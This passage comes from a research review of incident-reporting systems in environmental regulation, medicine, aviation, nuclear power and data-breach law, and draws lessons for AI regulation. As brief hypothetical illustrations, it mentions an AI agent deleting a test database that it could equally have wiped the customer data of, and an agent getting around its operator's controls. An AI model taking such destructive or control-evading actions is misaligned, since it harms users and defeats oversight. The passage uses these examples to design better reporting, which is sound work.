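*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, reports no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but whose violations were discovered in the same period. This comparison may have hidden an effect, however, because companies that regulators catch are probably inspected often.

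Short and Toffel's evidence seems better suited to the question. They found that enforcement and immunity were each associated with more disclosure, but this doesn't prove that immunity works only if there are inspections. The threat can also come from an employer. Railway workers, for example, valued protection because their own managers could discipline them. A safer claim is that leniency encourages disclosure only if there is some penalty for it to reduce.

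The violations that firms disclosed under the policy were mostly minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported case was less serious, and often concerned a failure to file paperwork. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* likewise found that companies tended to use the policy more for violations of reporting requirements than for emissions or permit violations.

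One reason may be that emissions are expensive to check. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for leaks, which produced at least 4 million data points to analyse. A missing form is much easier to find than a leak. AI developers might similarly report late paperwork and minor bugs without doing expensive searches for other problems.

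Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators evidently expected this, because they shifted enforcement away from those firms. The study's main weakness is that firms chose whether to disclose. A company that had just hired a competent environmental manager might have both disclosed violations and improved, even if the policy had no effect on its conduct.

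In the 2008 version of their paper, Toffel and Short found evidence that, among facilities with clean records, those that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found no such improvement among facilities with a history of problems. Regulators may therefore be making a mistake if they relax their scrutiny of every firm that confesses, including those that most need watching.

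Short discusses related work in *Virtue or Else* (Stanford Social Innovation Review). Firms were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them closely, but less likely when they had made them under an explicit threat. Inspection may therefore matter after a disclosure as well as before it.

### Admitting medical errors in Michigan

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation, although this could invite lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

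The monthly rate of new claims per 100,000 patient encounters fell from 7.03 to 4.52, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals' average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. These figures should have risen if candour had encouraged patients to sue.

The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that a comparison with 20 physician insurers suggested the hospitals in the study were resolving claims faster and reducing their costs more than their peers. The hospitals also had the unusual advantage of employing their doctors and owning their insurer, so one organisation could decide to admit an error and pay for it.

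Kachalia and colleagues measured claims and costs, but not whether doctors made fewer errors. They also studied disclosure to one injured patient at a time, whereas an AI developer that publishes a flaw may be informing thousands of potential plaintiffs, most of whom would otherwise never have known they had a case.

### Publicity about data breaches and unsafe workplaces

Starting in 2003, US states passed laws requiring companies that lost people's personal data to tell them. Because states passed these laws at different times, researchers could compare identity theft in states with and without one. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

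The estimate changed a good deal as the work progressed. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) found no statistically significant effect in a conference paper. By the time Schneier (2009) discussed the research in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the estimate was about 2%, based on data up to 2007. A true effect of a few per cent is plausible, but the estimate has changed too much to be considered precise.

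Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Schneier points out that people had become much more likely to report identity theft, which makes years hard to compare. The laws could also increase complaints, because a person who receives a warning letter may check their accounts and discover a theft they would have missed. That would make the laws look less effective than they were. Their possible effect was also limited, because breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose source was known.

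Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used a stronger design and found a much larger effect from publicity. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, except that OSHA publicises their violations. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

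After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and these workplaces had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers complied because they feared a costly response from their workers. Publicity may therefore have less effect where workers have little power or never hear the news. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson said that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, but that social media could give regulators another way to spread the news. The method measures only the effect of publicising penalties near the cutoff, and readers may respond differently to very large or very small cases.

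### When publicity and protection conflict

Protecting those who report failures encourages reporting, while publicity gives organisations more reason to prevent failures. The two work together only if they apply to different information. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, so employers could not avoid publicity by keeping quiet. If a regulator named every AI developer that voluntarily reported a near miss, it would be penalising cooperation and might well receive fewer reports.

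Data-breach laws carry this risk because they depend on firms to disclose their own embarrassing failures. Romanosky and colleagues could measure identity theft in states with such laws, but no list of disclosures would include breaches that companies never noticed or chose to hide. An AI regulator could reduce the conflict by publishing lessons from voluntary reports without names, and naming developers when it discovers a serious violation itself or catches them concealing one.

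Protection also works differently for workers than for companies. A pilot, nurse or train driver mainly fears discipline, which a regulator and an employer can agree to waive, but a company also fears for its sales and share price, which no regulator can protect. The railway pilot schemes suggest that protected workers will reveal dangerous faults their managers didn't know about, whereas companies used the EPA's policy mostly to disclose minor violations. An AI reporting scheme that offers leniency only to companies would therefore have weaker evidence behind it than one that also protects their workers.

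## Reporting systems in long use: aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had reporting systems for decades, long enough to show what happens to a report after someone files it. The systems differ in who reports, who reads the reports and what protection the reporter gets.

| | US aviation (ASRS) | US nuclear power (event reports) | US hospitals (internal systems) |
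|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, voluntarily | The plant's operator, by law | Nurses and other staff |
| Who receives | NASA, which has no enforcement power | The regulator | The hospital |
| Protection | Confidentiality and a waiver of some penalties | No immunity | Varies, with federal protection for some data shared outside |
| Who analyses | Experienced aviation staff | The regulator's risk analysts | The hospital's own staff |
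| What comes out | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | A probability of core damage and notices to other plants | Sometimes training, closer monitoring or a new policy |

### Aviation: a receiver that cannot punish

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, puts the total since the 1970s at more than 2.3 million.

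The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The reporter gets a second, more limited protection. A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA can still record the violation, and the waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. The waiver is narrower than the immunity of 1968 to 1971, which covered everyone involved in a near collision.

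NASA's analysts read the reports, remove the names and look for hazards. When they find an urgent one, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, but they cannot order a repair. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives a forecast of about 243 alerts that year, or roughly one for every 400 reports.

A popular reporting system can receive more reports than its staff can fully process. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told the news outlet InvestigateWest some years ago that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports was reaching record highs. At the time, about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but they fully processed only 20%. Full processing meant calling the reporter, writing a summary and adding it to the public database.

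Airlines and charter companies also run their own schemes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee of representatives from the company, the FAA and usually a union reviews each employee's report and decides how to respond. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers. Many airlines also analyse data recorded on routine flights, which can reveal a steep descent or a hard landing that nobody reported.

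A fall in reports to one of these schemes is hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events, fewer than the year before, and treats the fall as an encouraging sign that members had reduced their risks. But the foundation also planned to check for "reporting fatigue", and AIN had earlier reported the foundation's warning that employees might be taking part less. The high volume of reports to ASRS over the same period makes a drop in participation more likely.

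Accidents go to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Manufacturers, airlines and unions can take part in an investigation, and Wei and Heim note that access to information about the accident gives them a reason to do so. US law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company can help establish what went wrong without having the board's conclusions used against it in such a case. Plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts.

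### Why reporting can't take all the credit for safer flying

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting, because so much else changed. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes. Aircraft also gained equipment that warns of nearby terrain and traffic.

The effect of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on crashes is hard to isolate. The 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 helped bring about ASRS, but it also led the FAA to require ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners. Both measures arrived within about two years of the accident, and both should have reduced crashes into mountains. ASRS also covered the whole country, so there was no group of similar US airlines without it for comparison.

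Recent accident figures are too small and erratic to settle the question. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but passenger and crew deaths rose from 268 to 420. Whether 2025 was safer depends on which figure one uses, and a single crash of a large aircraft can change the death toll by hundreds.

The strongest evidence for ASRS is still the individual hazards it has helped to remove, such as a wrong altitude on an approach chart. Most of these hazards would never have caused a crash, so we can't work out how many lives ASRS has saved by counting them.

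### The 737 MAX: a known risk and no grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be climbing too steeply. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time and left it out of the pilots' manual.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the night before. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, helped by an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor it was using. They landed safely and recorded some of the symptoms in the maintenance log, but didn't mention the stall warning that had sounded for most of the flight or the switches they had used to regain control. The mechanics worked from this incomplete account, and the next crew didn't know how the previous one had saved the aircraft.

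In 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. The company judged that this was not a safety problem, planned to fix it in a later software update, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA then acted quickly, but only by giving pilots instructions. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add to their manuals a procedure for dealing with the fault. By early December its staff had estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

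The estimate covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. Only a few hundred were flying in December 2018, so it implied a small risk over the few months the repair was supposed to take. The estimate also assumed that almost every crew would respond correctly. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its crew had at first switched off the motor, as the FAA's procedure advised, but could not regain control. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

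US pilots had sent ASRS several complaints about the MAX in the meantime, including one about how little information was in the manual. More such reports would probably not have changed the outcome, because the FAA already knew about the fault after the first crash. It relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots and accepted the risk until the repair was ready. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if a developer reported a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people were using and promised a fix within weeks. It would help to decide beforehand how large a risk justifies withdrawing the model, and who has to show that any temporary precautions work.

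### Nuclear power: mandatory reports and inspection by peers

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not heard about Davis-Besse and made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

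The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which shares lessons between plants and inspects them. Teams that include staff from other companies visit and rate each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Plant owners have an unusually strong reason to pressure each other, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

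The secrecy encourages frankness, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the inspections work. The inspections do miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid over several years. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had noticed.

Separately from INPO, US law requires nuclear plants to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually within 60 days. These include unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, so plants must report many events that hurt nobody. The NRC publishes the reports, and filing one doesn't protect the plant from penalties. This system is nearly the opposite of ASRS. It can work partly because there are few plants, each has permanent NRC inspectors on site, and an unplanned shutdown would be hard to hide.

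### Turning an event into a probability

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two ways to calculate this. If equipment was broken but no emergency began, analysts work out how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If an emergency did begin, such as a loss of power, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage given what happened.

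The second calculation uses a computer model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. It has four steps:

1. Set the probability of the emergency that happened to 1, and that of every other emergency to 0.
2. Mark any equipment that failed, or was out of service, as failed.
3. Leave equipment that worked at its usual probability of failure, since it might have failed on another day.
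4. Work out the probability of each combination that ends in core damage, and add them up.

Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing, and would suffer core damage if it lost outside power and both generators. If the failures are independent, a storm that cuts outside power creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. If one generator is already broken, the chance is 1 in 100. Either storm may pass with nothing visibly going wrong, but the second is 100 times as dangerous. Real models also allow for a single cause that disables both generators, such as debris in the cooling water.

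One of the most serious recent events happened at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. A windstorm with gusts of up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power supplies. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. About ten hours later, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators routed the water around the strainer. The plant regained outside power after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged.

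In *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds*, Hunter (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 1. He marked the strainer as clogged and a fire pump that was under maintenance as unavailable. Because the power was out for most of a day, he ruled out restoring it in the first 12 hours. The model then produced a list of ways the event could have led to core damage. The table shows the six most likely.

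| What else would have had to go wrong | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesel generators fail, and so do both steam-driven cooling pumps | 2.3 in 10,000 | 35.2% |
| Both generators fail; portable generators work, but operators cannot vent the containment | 0.94 in 10,000 | 14.6% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.61 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Both generators fail, and operators do not declare the long blackout that triggers use of portable equipment | 0.48 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
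| A generator works, but several later cooling systems fail | 0.41 in 10,000 | 6.4% |
| A generator works, but both steam-driven pumps fail and operators do not lower the reactor's pressure | 0.34 in 10,000 | 5.3% |

The average estimate was 1 in 1,250 after including the less likely combinations and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is above roughly 1 in a million, and calls it "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000.

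Hunter calculated that without the portable equipment, the probability would have been 7.8 in 1,000, almost ten times as high. The NRC had ordered plants to prepare for extreme events with such equipment in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The lesson from Fukushima apparently made this later event less dangerous, even though the operators never had to use the equipment.

These figures are uncertain. Hunter gives a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. If human errors in using the portable equipment were five times as likely as he assumed, the average estimate would rise to 1.9 in 1,000. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives a preliminary estimate of 1 in 1,000, which would have made the event "significant" and put it in reports to Congress. The NRC sent its analysis to the plant's operator for review, and revised its treatment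 of power recovery after the operator and an industry group commented. The revision may well have been right, but it shows why a regulator should publish its assumptions as well as the result.

The NRC next modelled a similar storm at eight other plants and found no risk high enough to justify immediate action. It then sent all US plants a notice listing features that would reduce the danger, such as a way to bypass a clogged strainer or a generator that doesn't need the same cooling water (NRC, 2021). The notice imposed no new requirements, so each plant could decide whether to change anything.

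### What the precursor programme leaves out

Most reported events are minor. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts dismissed 141 of the 165 event reports in 2024 after an initial screening and studied the other 24 in more detail. Nine of those 24 were precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth precursor, a generator that failed during a test, for which the plant had not filed an event report.

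The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Hunter found no significant change in their frequency during the decade and concludes that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working, but other explanations also fit the data. Two events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74, so one more or one fewer bad storm would have changed that total substantially. A steady rate also doesn't show what would have happened with weaker oversight.

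The calculation is an appealing approach for AI because it ranks near misses by how close they came to disaster rather than by the harm they did. But it depends on knowing the main routes to core damage and having decades of data on pumps and generators. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent that gets around its operator's controls. An investigator could still consider the same questions without numbers, such as which safeguards failed, which remained, and whether a single cause could have defeated them all. The answers would support a rough ranking but not a reliable probability.

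### Medicine: millions of reports in England

England set up a voluntary national system for reporting patient safety incidents in 2003. The health service closed it in June 2024 because its technology had aged, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), receives about 3 million records a year.

Staff can use LFPSE to record risks and examples of good care as well as incidents. However, of the 834,454 events in NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)*, about 97% were incidents and only 1.4% were examples of good care.

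More than 8,000 records a day is too many for experts to read the way ASRS analysts read theirs. A system this large can help find patterns, but its managers have to rely on software, sampling or local staff to decide which reports to examine closely. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes the English arrangements for reporting, investigation and oversight as complex and fragmented, and notes criticism of slow progress on safety despite two decades of attention from policymakers.

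The number of recorded events has risen every year. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* attributes this mainly to a better recording culture and warns against assuming that hospitals with few records are safe. The warning is sensible, but for the same reason the counts cannot show whether the system has made patients safer.

### How much harm hospitals miss

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a way to find harm without relying on reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice for hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Reviewers identified cases of harm in a sample of patients, and HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured those cases.

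HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of cases of patient harm, although all 189 hospitals in the sample had such a system. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious cases, those that ended in death or permanent disability.

In 61% of all the cases, staff didn't think the event was something they should report. In another 25%, the event was of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear of punishment was therefore not the main reason events went unreported. Protection from discipline does little to get a nurse to report an infection that the nurse regards as a normal complication.

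Hospital incident reports often led to no change in policy. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) quotes the finding that hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported, and changed a policy after 5 of them.

HHS OIG published a new study in July 2025, based on patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 cases of harm, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not determine whether hospitals had captured the rest. The increase from 14% in the earlier study to 35% can't show that staff had become more willing to report, because the new study counted cases that a hospital had found by any method, while the earlier one counted only incident reports. Reviews of medical records picked up 54% of the captured cases and real-time patient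 monitoring 40%.

Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. They again missed cases most often because staff didn't consider them harm, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this to the narrow definitions that many hospitals used. HHS OIG had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured cases. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11.

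Legal duties to report did not ensure that cases reached the government. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases, and they reported 5. Nursing homes did somewhat better with serious falls, which are hard to overlook, but HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that they failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization.

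In 2005 Congress created a voluntary national system of patient safety organisations, which collect data from hospitals under a promise of confidentiality. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concludes that the programme has helped some hospitals but has fallen short as a way of learning nationally. Twenty years after the law passed, some hospitals still withhold data because they aren't sure that the legal protection will hold, and definitions of harm vary so widely that the data they do share is hard to combine.

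### Medical devices that fail without a report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had trouble learning about faulty medical devices. In 1986 auditors working for Congress estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Manufacturers already had a duty to report, and in 1990 Congress extended it to hospitals.

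Medical device reporting still had gaps. For about two decades, surgeons used power morcellators to cut tissue into pieces they could remove through a small incision. If the tissue contained an undetected cancer, the device could spread it through the patient's abdomen. The FDA received no reports of this until December 2013, when a doctor injured this way went public, and it received hundreds over the next few years. The device had worked as designed and the harm appeared only later, so hospitals may not have considered it a device failure. Some AI harms could go unreported for the same reason, such as harm from bad advice that a user follows weeks after the conversation.

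### Design features that recur, and what they can prove

When a report led to a repair, someone with technical knowledge had usually read it soon after it arrived and could contact whoever could fix the problem. At ASRS these readers are former pilots and controllers, and at the NRC they are risk analysts. Hospitals receive many reports but investigate few of them. The better systems also have another way to find failures, such as flight data, resident inspectors or reviews of medical records, which helps show what the reports miss.

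Separating the body that receives reports from the one that enforces the rules matters most when reporting is voluntary. Wei and Heim add that regulators may have their own reason not to ask for reports, because a large number of failures can make the regulator look bad. A regulator can collect useful reports if the events are hard to hide, as the NRC does. Legal duties to report have worked much less well in hospitals, where a missed diagnosis or an infection is easy to overlook.

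Wei and Heim compare nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They recommend several reporting channels when different people see different parts of a problem. For example, the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife has at least ten smaller sources in addition to its main one, and by one estimate it receives reports of 91% of collisions involving airliners. But channels need coordination. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

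Wei and Heim also warn about vague or badly drawn thresholds. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. They cite an estimate by Kesari that states that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. This is better evidence than most in the comparison because it uses differences between states.

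Most of the remaining evidence is descriptive and cannot prove that a feature caused an improvement. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, so they had little chance of finding industries that became safe without it. The features also occur together. ASRS combined a trusted receiver, a waiver of penalties, expert readers and early consultation with the industry, and nobody has tested the system without one of them. The railway scheme copied much of this design, with NASA as the receiver, yet few railways joined. Something about aviation other than the system's design may therefore explain part of ASRS's success.

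### Where AI differs

Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model will transfer easily to AI, partly because AI developers are competitive and secretive. Unions also help to run some of the airline programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Close cooperation between regulator and industry, which helped in aviation, could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

AI failures are also harder to classify and fix. A general-purpose model can cause harm in medicine, finance and many other fields, each with its own regulator. The AI field has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents. A mechanic can replace a faulty part, but a developer may only be able to make a model's failure less frequent, because models fail probabilistically.

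The people who first notice a failure may not contact the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For AI, the equivalent of the shop is often a company that built an app on someone else's model. If a law requires only developers to report, many failures won't reach the government unless the app companies pass on their customers' complaints.

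## Studies of learning: whether small failures prepare anyone for large ones

A report of a small failure can help prevent a disaster only if people treat it as a warning and the failure shares a cause with the disaster. Researchers have tested the first condition using experiments and the records of airlines and space agencies. Safety engineers have argued about the second since the 1930s.

### People who escape tend to feel safer

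In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck averted failure. They rated the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and both more favourably than the one who had failed.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment on the bias with 692 people instead of the original 20. People again rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well.

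In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk to take. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about the near misses felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They concluded that the people weren't simply reasoning correctly from the evidence. Surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, so relaxing a little afterwards may be correct. But if a rover has failed in 4 of 10 storms and survives an eleventh, its failure rate falls only from 40% to 36%, which gives little reason to change plans.

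Most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that a near miss looks resilient if good work seems to have prevented the accident, and vulnerable if luck seems to have prevented it.

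Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the effect to people ignoring the general failure rate, and argues that they do so more when they concentrate on the details of the specific case. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed how people bought and sold insurance when they had to guess what others would do, but not how individuals valued the insurance on their own.

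An incident form can counter the reassuring interpretation by including questions about what stopped the harm, whether that would work next time, and what would have happened without it. For example, a report that an agent deleted a test database but no customer data was lost is less reassuring if it also records that the agent had permission to delete the customer database and that nothing would have stopped it.

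### Large failures get the attention

The space shuttle programme made the mistake seen in the experiments. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003 foam struck the wing of Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

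Foam had come off the shuttle on many earlier flights. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan writes that anomalies were so common on the shuttle that managers and engineers stopped seeing them as signs of danger. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance. The same thing had happened with the eroding rubber seals that destroyed Challenger in 1986.

A run of lucky escapes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each foam strike had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying a shuttle, there would still be a 60% chance of 25 strikes in a row doing no serious harm.

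Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for the same pattern across the whole launch industry, analysing more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held, about 70% of the lessons from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% from a success.

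Organisations learned poorly from near misses and small failures, which weakens the case for early reporting. But "knowledge" in this study is inferred from later launch results, not from any measurement of what engineers knew. A launch failure also usually brings a pause, a redesign and new funding, any of which could reduce later failures. Organisations that failed repeatedly may have left the business, which would make the survivors look like good learners. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Desai still advised companies to study small failures, since waiting for large ones is a costly way to learn.

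Airlines do better, but they also overlook some warnings in a similar way. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. According to Newswise, they learned from near misses only if the danger was obvious. They took seriously fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention when an aircraft rolled on the runway when it should have been stationary, which had not yet caused an accident. AI developers have few past disasters to help them recognize which near misses are dangerous.

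Near misses may also go unreported when they matter most. Madsen examined two decades of problems on NASA's uncrewed flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) summarises the results. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. A developer under pressure to launch might therefore report fewer near misses when it is taking more risks.

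### Varied failures teach more than repeated ones

The kind of failure also affects what an organisation learns. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted their causes into 23 categories. They scored the variety of each event's causes as −Σ *P* ln *P*, where *P* is the share of causes in each category. An event with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while an event with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores 1.10.

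Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower.

Airlines learned much less from repeated errors of the same type. Having had more errors of a given type did not reduce later errors of that type, except for events with a single cause. One reason may be that an airline that keeps having pilot errors can blame the pilots without looking for other causes. An executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at one airline within a year. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane in one, and in the other a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which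 lost their oil in flight. The airline looked for a connection and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry.

This is a correlation, and the across-event measure also rises with the number of events an airline has had, so it is hard to separate variety from experience, although Haunschild and Sullivan control for the number of earlier events. Airlines with more severe past events had higher rates afterwards, which complicates the idea that severe failures teach the most, but some airlines may have been more dangerous throughout.

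Variety mainly benefited specialist airlines, which had simpler operations. More complex airlines learned from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. A developer whose model writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software is probably more like the complex airlines. If so, the developer needs its rivals' incident reports as well as its own.

### Heinrich's ratio

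In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers later drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion.

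Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's ratio has no reliable foundation. Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check how he counted the 300 no-injury accidents, which few companies would have recorded. His description of the figures also changed between editions of his book. Later researchers obtained different ratios. In 1969 Frank Bird used reports from 297 companies to put the ratio at 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

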